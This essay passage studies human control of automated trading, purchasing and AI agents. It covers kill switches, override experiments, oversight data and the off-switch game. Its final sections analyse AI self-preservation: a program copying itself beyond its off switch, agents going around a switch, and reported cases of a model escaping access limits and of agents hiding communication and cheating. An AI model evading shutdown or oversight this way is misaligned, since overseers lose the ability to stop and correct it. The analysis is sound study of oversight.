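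The technicians searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old Power Peg code on those servers and caused them to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Undoing a software change on the day a system breaks is a sensible first step, but it made the problem worse here because nobody knew that one server had never received the change.

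Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Its staff could have stopped the trading without knowing the cause by disconnecting SMARS from the market, but the SEC found that Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the losses built up evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting after five minutes would have saved it about $400 million.

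### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, jointly traced it to a mutual fund company hedging against a fall in share prices. At 2:32 p.m., the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

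The joint report, quoted on the London School of Economics site LSE Blogs, says the program was instructed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. This standing instruction is about as simple as a reorder point, and on an ordinary day it would have kept the sale small compared with the market. But volume can rise without any new long-term buyers, because traders' programs may be passing the same contracts back and forth. If volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 1,800 a minute instead of 900, even if nobody wants to keep them.

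By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. According to joint report figures quoted in Mother Jones (2010), traders who were changing their holdings rather than planning to resell within minutes sold more than 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. Orders waiting to buy fell below 1 percent of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and it soon began to rise.

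The exchange had built this mechanism to keep stop-loss orders from sending prices into a downward spiral. Many investors leave these orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level. A falling price triggers these sales, which push the price down further and trigger more sales. The mechanism pauses trading when stop-loss orders would otherwise lead to trades below a set price range (IFM, 2011). During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes no trades.

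Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is crashing, but trading programs can send thousands of orders in that time. Before the pause, sellers used up each new buying order almost as soon as it arrived. During the pause, buying orders could pile up, and according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, this supplied the buyers the market badly needed. The mechanism reacted to the price alone, so nobody had to work out the cause first, as Knight's technicians later tried to do.

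The pause did not stop the program that had started the trouble. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The selling did little further harm once there were enough buyers.

CME Group credits the pause with the recovery of the whole stock market that day. It has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause. The joint report, published by the SEC, makes a weaker claim, that selling pressure partly eased. The pause applied only to the E-Mini. According to the report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place that afternoon at prices more than 60 percent away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later canceled many of these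 trades. The main indices closed about 3 percent down.

### Trading limits and kill switches

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that these controls comply with the rule.

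US regulators later added price bands for individual shares. If a share's price stays outside a band around its recent average, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The European Union went further in its rules for firms that trade by algorithm, which have applied since January 2018. These firms must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and have a kill switch that covers every exchange they trade on. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After a preset number of repeated trades, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, a rule that closely fits Knight's fault. The US market access rule does not mention a kill switch, but large US exchanges offer one to brokers.

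A kill switch shortens only the last delay in the formula, the time for a stop to take effect. At Knight, it would have helped only after someone had decided to press it. An automatic limit also removes the two human delays, noticing the problem and deciding to stop.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion by the end, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, SMARS would have stopped after about a second if the limit had blocked new orders. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

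The rule had been in force for a year when SMARS failed, so the rule alone was not enough to protect Knight. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the requirements, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule.

### Whether a preset limit is human control

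Both cases suggest that automatic limits can stop a machine in time when people watching a screen cannot. It is less clear whether this counts as human control, since no person takes part when the limit stops the machine.

There is a good case that a limit set in advance counts as human control. People choose the limit when they have time to think, and the machine has to follow it later, when they would not have time. Suppose the owner of the bottle factory has the production line stop whenever the warehouse holds 60,000 unsold bottles. The line then stops after ten days, even if the owner is on vacation. Most people would say this owner has more control over the factory than one who reads the stock report twice a year.

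However, a limit is also a standing instruction, and it can fail like the one it restrains if whoever sets it does not foresee the right danger. Knight had a control that kept its order prices within 9.5 percent of the best market price. The control did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had, and it would not have stopped a large number of orders at normal prices.

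Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system so that it would stop offering prices after its first trade. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Limits also stop things that should continue. If the bottle factory builds up 80,000 bottles every fall for the Christmas trade, the limit of 60,000 will halt it every year. The owner will probably raise the limit to 100,000, which will let the factory make 40,000 more useless bottles in spring before it stops.

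A preset limit gives people control over how much can go wrong, as long as someone chose the number for a reason and reviews it when conditions change. That control is valuable, but it falls short of the reassurance that people can step in whenever they like, because those who rely on a limit have accepted that they cannot always intervene in time. They still decide whether to restart the machine after it stops, and they can take as long as they need to decide.

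### Losses too small to notice

A preset limit does not help when each transaction looks normal. Harm can also build up slowly through many slightly bad deals, and people may never notice it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which nobody could step in while AI agents traded people's belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack for a week, and then the employees met to hand over the goods. One participant found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

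Anthropic ran the market four times at once, and only one run determined who got what. In that run, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The participants did not know about the difference in models.

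People with Haiku, the weaker model, did worse, completing about two fewer deals on average. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

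The participants could barely tell Opus's results from Haiku's, if at all. Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs and asked them to rank the runs from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If all 28 had chosen by flipping a coin, a split at least this uneven would have come up about a third of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06.

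Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. But only 28 people ranked the runs, so the ranking could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the difference. People may also have ranked a run highly because they liked what they got, even if they had paid a few dollars too much. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small items with colleagues, so they may have cared less about price than a firm's purchasing department would.

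In one respect, problems were easier to notice in the test than they would be in real life, because participants could compare four versions of the same market side by side, while an ordinary customer sees only one. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' initial asking prices.

Suppose a household's agent makes 300 purchases a year and pays $2.45 too much each time. If nobody notices, the household loses $735 a year for as long as it keeps the agent. Anthropic found the gap only because it gave different agents the same items to trade. A firm could run a similar check by having a second agent, built on a different model, get prices for a sample of its purchases.

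### OpenAI's 35 seconds

AI companies have begun to publish how fast they can stop their own systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from November 2026, OpenAI states that a model can produce output for a research job for at most 35 seconds after a central system receives an order to halt that job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces a system for halting research jobs. Each job has its own ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing more output. A halt order withdraws that permission, so stopping a job does not depend on its own code obeying a shutdown command. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that halts are delayed because the software stores permissions for a short time to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, every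 job loses its permission and the models stop.

Knight would have lost far less if it had stopped SMARS within 35 seconds. At its average pace, SMARS would have made about 52,000 unwanted trades in that time and lost about $6 million.

But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program gives the order. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring software detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

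OpenAI had set targets for the earlier delays in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Knight's staff had no such deadline and kept looking for the cause while the losses grew.

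If every step takes as long as these targets allow, the model keeps running for 60 minutes and 35 seconds after the monitoring system first detects the problem. The halt accounts for less than 1 percent of that time, so making it instant would change very little. Whether an hour is fast enough depends on what the machine is doing. The bottle factory would add about 250 unsold bottles in an hour, while Knight, at its average rate of loss, would have lost more than $600 million.

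## Whether people use the power to overrule

An alert that arrives in time helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Suppose a wholesaler's software places 1,200 orders a day. A reviewer needs about five minutes to check an order properly against recent sales, the stock on hand and the supplier's price, so checking them all would take 100 hours. One reviewer working eight hours could check 96 orders, or 8 percent, so the wholesaler would need 12 or 13 reviewers to check every order.

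If the wholesaler tells its one reviewer to approve all 1,200 orders anyway, the reviewer has 24 seconds for each. Every order will be marked as approved by a human, although the reviewer only had time to glance at the product and quantity.

The reviewer could instead read 96 orders picked at random. If six of the 1,200 are wrong, this catches about one bad order every two days. An approval threshold makes catching bad orders more likely if they tend to be large. Either way, the reviewer spends most of the day approving good orders.

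Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many harmless warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them. Both come from habits that usually work. A reviewer at this wholesaler who approves every order without reading it is right 99.5 percent of the time.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

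On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a London trader at the US bank Citigroup set out to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The trading system then prepared to sell 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, in 349 separate orders totaling $444 billion.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, later fined Citigroup's London broker £27.8 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), one field on the trader's screen normally showed an order's total value, but its price feed was down that morning. The system therefore multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected that number, so went on to the next step without checking the other fields that showed the correct total.

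A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England, which also investigated, counted 65 hard blocks that a trader could not override. The other 646 were soft warnings, and one click dismissed them all. One soft warning should have shown the value of the whole basket of shares, but because of the missing feed it showed only that the system could not find the figure. Reading the full list at two seconds a line would have taken almost 24 minutes. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

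The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the orders. The trader then clicked OK in a final confirmation box that correctly showed the remaining total of $196 billion.

Alert fatigue may explain why the trader clicked past the 711 warnings, but it explains the last box less well, because that box showed a single total more than 3,000 times too large. Automation bias fits better there, since the trader had already seen a figure that matched the intended $58 million and may have felt no need to check another.

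The staff who were supposed to monitor such orders also missed the mistake. The usual desk had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. The second desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. As share prices fell across Europe, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, but did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own bank. A third team's monitoring system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31 a.m., 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order.

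The trader found the mistake 11 minutes after placing the order, at 9:07, because a separate risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares. Canceling the order took several attempts and another three minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

Automatic controls did far better than people that morning, holding back about $418 billion of the $444 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but nobody had added one in London. The FCA found that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Staff had also loosened a control that suspends sales of a share once its price moves too far, raising its limit from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump. Nobody reviewed the new setting for two years.

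### When stepping in makes things worse

The Citigroup trader did use the power to overrule, and the software's warnings were right. Stepping in is worthwhile only if the person is good enough at telling the machine's mistakes from its correct decisions. Suppose a wrong order costs a firm $10,000 if it goes through, and canceling a correct one costs $2,000 in lost sales. If *p* is the probability that the order is wrong, canceling it pays on average when

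*p* × $10,000 > (1 − *p*) × $2,000,

which means when *p* is greater than one in six. A buyer who cancels orders on weaker suspicions than that will cost the firm money, even if some of the canceled orders really were wrong.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested buyers' judgment at a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store and recommended removing parts with weak sales from the shelves. The buyers, whom the study calls merchants, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

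For each part, the researchers had the retailer follow the software in about 15 percent of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main analysis used only the 4,397 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores. Because the same part stayed in some stores and left others, the researchers could directly compare the merchants' decision with the software's.

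The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent, but the effect depended on a product's stage of life. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent for parts new to the market and lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

The researchers think merchants knew things about new parts that the software could not. A new part has no sales history. While cars are under warranty, dealerships handle the repairs and buy parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch, so these manufacturers learn early which parts fail. Merchants said they often talked to suppliers about this. For a ten-year-old part, the sales history already contains most of what a supplier could tell them.

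*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports a second experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which still did the rest of the calculation. Profit was 4.92 percent higher than when the algorithm ran without their input. People may do more good by correcting an algorithm's inputs than by overruling its decisions, but the two experiments covered different decisions and different products, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

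In the second experiment, which covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, Kesavan and colleagues also ranked the products by how much they had earned the year before. The top fifth accounted for about 97 percent of the gain from human adjustments, and the top tenth alone for about two-thirds. In three of the lower tenths, adjustments reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for lower-earning established products almost as often as for higher-earning ones, at about 79 and 82 percent. A reviewer who can read only a small share of the orders could therefore still achieve much of the gain by choosing those for the highest-earning products.

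### Store managers and the automated order

Supermarket managers change automated orders too, sometimes for good reasons. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. Their changes accounted for the labor of unpacking deliveries and the extra sales that come from fuller shelves, both of which the system left out. The researchers then built a method that learned from these changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar stock levels, and reduced the need for later overrides.

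*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* reports that staff at an upmarket European chain accepted about 79 percent of the system's proposed orders for fresh food unchanged. They cut the proposed order 15 percent of the time when a product had not run out recently and 21 percent of the time when it had, although running out would seem to be a reason to order more.

The study attributes this to censorship bias, in which people mistake sales for demand. Say a store stocks 30 yogurts and sells the last one at noon. The sales report shows 30, but customers might have bought 60 if the shelf had stayed full. The software estimates the missing sales and proposes a larger order, which looks excessive to an employee who remembers selling 30. The employee cuts the order, and the yogurt runs out again. In a simulation, blocking reductions after a recent shortage prevented many repeat shortages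 while adding little to the cost of holding stock.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, covering a wider range of firms, and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward changes usually helped. The supermarket's staff may therefore have been right to cut some orders, though not those that followed a shortage. A firm that measures which kinds of override its own staff get right can allow those and restrict the others.

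### Hands off the Wheel

Amazon restricted overrides much more broadly. Its vendor managers used to decide how much to buy from a brand, which warehouses to send the goods to and what to pay. In 2012, senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to make these decisions, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*. Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine learning team, recalls that textbook forecasting methods worked on perhaps 1,000 products, while Amazon had 20 million. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with the actual figures.

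The forecasts first appeared as advice in vendor managers' software. In 2015 the program became Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers soon set high targets for the share of actions that staff should leave entirely to the software. In some cases a vendor manager needed a category manager's approval to overrule it, the reverse of the usual approval threshold, which requires a person to approve the software's action.

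According to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, Amazon staff could at first easily override the company's ordering software. For example, a manager could order more of a brand's product if the brand was planning an advertising campaign that the software had not accounted for. As the software proved accurate, Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes and made staff justify them, and staff became reluctant to make any. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, nevertheless thought the software did the job better than people had.

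A rule like this changes what is sensible for an employee even when it forbids nothing. A manager who follows the software and runs out of stock can blame the software, while one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has a written justification on file. Wiener had noticed the same wish to blame a device. An employee who is 70 percent sure that the software is wrong may therefore leave its order alone, even if changing it would benefit the firm.

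Amazon had a good case for limiting overrides on products with long sales histories, where the car-parts merchants also did worse than software. But those merchants were useful because they had private information, and a general rule against overriding discourages people from using such information, including news of an advertising campaign.

People can also correct the software's inputs. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* recounts that Herbrich could not believe Amazon's system had trouble forecasting demand for white socks. He ordered a review, which found 58,000 color categories in the data, many of them misspellings or unusual spellings. Standardizing the colors fixed the problem. Overriding the sock orders would have corrected individual orders but left the faulty data in place. Such a correction requires someone who knows that demand for white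 socks should be easy to forecast, and a firm may have fewer such people once its employees stop doing the buying.

Managers at Amazon's warehouses, by contrast, have recently overruled software more often than the company wanted. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that managers repeatedly overrode, disabled or bypassed programs that recommend where to move workers as volumes change. They complained that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns and did not account for what was happening on the floor. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change the managers' behavior and planned to have its systems enforce the decisions, with "hard enforcement" as a goal for 2026.

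These managers were quite willing to step in. If Amazon carries out the plan, its executives will still be able to change the software, but the people in the warehouse will have less power to overrule it. The employees who first see that something is wrong may then be unable to intervene.

### How supervision changes with experience

Amazon's vendor managers stopped intervening partly because their employer pushed them to. People who choose how closely to supervise a machine also supervise it less as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

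More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions behind them. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

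Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. The change is similar for a purchasing manager who stops signing every order and starts investigating unusual ones, and the experiments on overrides suggest that this can be a better use of time. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

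The same figures can also suggest complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that in more than 90 percent of turns, even experienced users do not intervene. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, highlights that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. There also appears to be less supervision of harder work. On Anthropic's public service for developers, people were involved in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Many interruptions were also not made to catch an error. In 7 percent of them, for example, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

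A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user will approve 95 of every 100 proposed actions if 95 are fine. A rising interruption rate does not prove that users are watching closely either, since experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The experienced group may also have been different from the start. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day.

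The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest account of complacency, in which people just stop looking. Whether their supervision works depends on how many bad actions they let through. A firm could measure this for its own buyers by planting wrong orders, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching a supplier. If the buyers reject nine out of ten, they are reading what they approve.

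Purchasing may be worse than programming in this respect. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's public service, and finance and e-commerce for no more than a few percent each. Programmers can run code to see whether it works before they release it, but a shop owner has no comparable way to test an order of candles before paying for it. Anthropic notes that people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

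Supervision also depends partly on the agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognizes that it is unsure. Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, could have avoided the egg order by asking the baristas first.

Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, saying this would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells agents, but the wholesaler's reviewer, who has 24 seconds per order, is a good example of the problem it describes.

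### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act does not generally require people to approve every action. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

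These duties address several of the failures at Citigroup and Amazon. It would be hard to defend oversight as effective if a pop-up hid 693 of its 711 warnings or the overseer lacked the authority to overrule the system. But the article mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. It cannot ensure that a tired reviewer will use the stop button, and it sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision.

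The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, includes human oversight among the postponed obligations. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2028.

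Ordinary purchasing software is not on the Annex III list, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. A system that reorders kettles or steel would therefore normally fall outside Article 14, however much it spends. An agent with a broader job could be partly covered. Mona, for example, screened job applicants in Stockholm as well as ordering the café's supplies. From December 2027, the Act would probably require human oversight of an agent like Mona when it hires staff, but not when it orders supplies.

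## Whether a capable machine would accept being stopped

A stop button works only if the machine does not resist it. The shelving factory's reorder rule cannot resist, because nothing in its calculation refers to the manager or to the program itself. It runs the same way just before the manager switches it off as at any other time. Kill switches in share trading also rely on software that cannot resist them.

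A program that plans toward a goal considers several possible actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one that scores best. If its predictions include the chance that someone will switch it off, that chance affects the scores.

Suppose the factory replaces its rule with a program whose goal is to keep the presses supplied for a year. The program estimates a 98 percent chance of success if it keeps running, and 70 percent if the manager halts it and buys steel by hand. It puts the chance of a halt at 10 percent. If it leaves the manager's switch alone, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 percent. Copying itself to a server that the switch does not reach raises this to 98 percent. The program therefore copies itself, even though it has no instinct to survive and nobody wrote code telling it to avoid the switch.

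### Staying on as a means to an end

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in operation, because it can hardly achieve anything once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if its designers give it no fear of death, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Arthur Samuel argued against Wiener that machines have no will. Omohundro's argument holds even if Samuel was right, because staying on is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention.

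Russell uses the argument against Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that "even if we could" keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", people should feel greatly humbled. Russell considers this reliance on the off switch misplaced, since a superintelligent machine would take steps to disable it. But Turing relied on the switch less than Russell suggests, because he did not claim that it would work.

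The argument depends on a system keeping the same goal over time and planning far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter. Many buying agents do neither. If an agent's task is to find a sign-in service by five o'clock, switching it off at six does not affect that task. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, could not keep to its own discount policy for a week, so it probably could not have carried out a year-long plan to stay switched on.

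Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* raises a related doubt, arguing that there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, even in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. It still finds cause for concern because the agents communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating. But Omohundro's argument does not depend on volition, since it requires only that the steel program have a goal and a forecast. The objection about short, unstable goals is harder to answer, although it weakens as firms give agents longer jobs. Luna, for example, has the task of running a shop in San Francisco and making a profit, with no end date.

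### The off-switch game

Russell also worked with three other researchers to turn the question into a small mathematical model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth *u* to a human. The human knows *u*, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human decide. The table shows what the human gets.

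| Robot's choice | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *u* | *u* |
| Defer | *u* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

For example, a buying agent must decide whether to order extra steel before an expected price rise. The order has a 0.6 probability of gaining $10,000 and a 0.4 probability of losing $10,000. In thousands of dollars, placing the order is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a faultless manager, who would allow a good order and block a bad one, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent gains by leaving the switch in place because the manager has information the agent lacks.

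Real managers make mistakes. If the manager decides wrongly at rate *e*, whether the order is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring to the manager is worth more on average than acting alone, which is worth 2, as long as the manager's error rate *e* is below 0.4. If the manager is wrong 30 percent of the time, deferring is worth 3 on average. If the manager decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, so the agent does better to act alone.

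Suppose a more confident agent puts the probability that the order is good at 0.95 and the probability that it is bad at 0.05. Acting is then worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so deferring is better only if the manager's error rate *e* is below 0.05, down from 0.4 for the less confident agent. If the manager is wrong one time in ten, the less confident agent still does better by deferring, but the more confident one would get 8.5 by deferring and 9 by acting.

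In both cases the limit equals the agent's own estimate of the chance that the order is bad. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent defers only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself. Greater confidence therefore makes a machine less willing to defer. The effect is the same when the confidence is unjustified, even though people need the switch most when the machine is confident and wrong.

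Larger possible losses give even a confident machine more reason to defer. If a bad order would cost 100 instead of 10, acting is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5*e*, where *e* is the manager's error rate. A machine that is 95 percent sure should therefore defer to any manager who is wrong less than about a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action with probability π(*u*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*u*/β)), where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β at 10, the human decides wrongly 27 percent of the time when 10 is at stake, but almost never when 100 is. If the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the better of the other two choices by

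Δ = σ² × E[π′(*u*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here E[π′(*u*)] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears if the robot is certain (σ = 0). The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random.

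Sometimes a machine should refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler an off switch. Firms sometimes apply similar reasoning to their staff, as Amazon did when it discouraged managers from overruling its ordering software. At Amazon, people compared the results and decided whose judgment to trust, whereas in the off-switch game the machine makes that comparison itself.

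Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a buying agent with no idea what its principal wants cannot pick an order worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from, as a buying agent with a large catalog does.

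### Objections to the model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information about *u*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide whether to act. A buying agent, for example, can look up steel prices without asking its manager.

Others object to the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers the bell curve and the formula for human error unrealistic, and shows how to find the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the setting of such a reformulation artificial and proposes another. Neither undermines the main result, because the steel calculations don't use the bell curve or the error formula, and the 2025 paper likewise concludes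 that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain what people want and knows they are irrational.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, and proves that the machine may then have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For instance, a manager blocks all offers of cheap steel from unknown suppliers because most of them are frauds. The agent has checked one such supplier and found it genuine, so the order is worth 10 if the agent acts and 0 if it defers to the manager. The agent does better by going around the switch, even though the manager has reasoned correctly.

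The agent could send the manager its evidence, but a reviewer with 24 seconds for each order would not have time to read it. The 2024 paper also warns that simple attempts to encourage deference may backfire when information is incomplete. It proves that a machine can always defer to a human who is perfectly rational and fully informed, but few purchasing managers meet both conditions.

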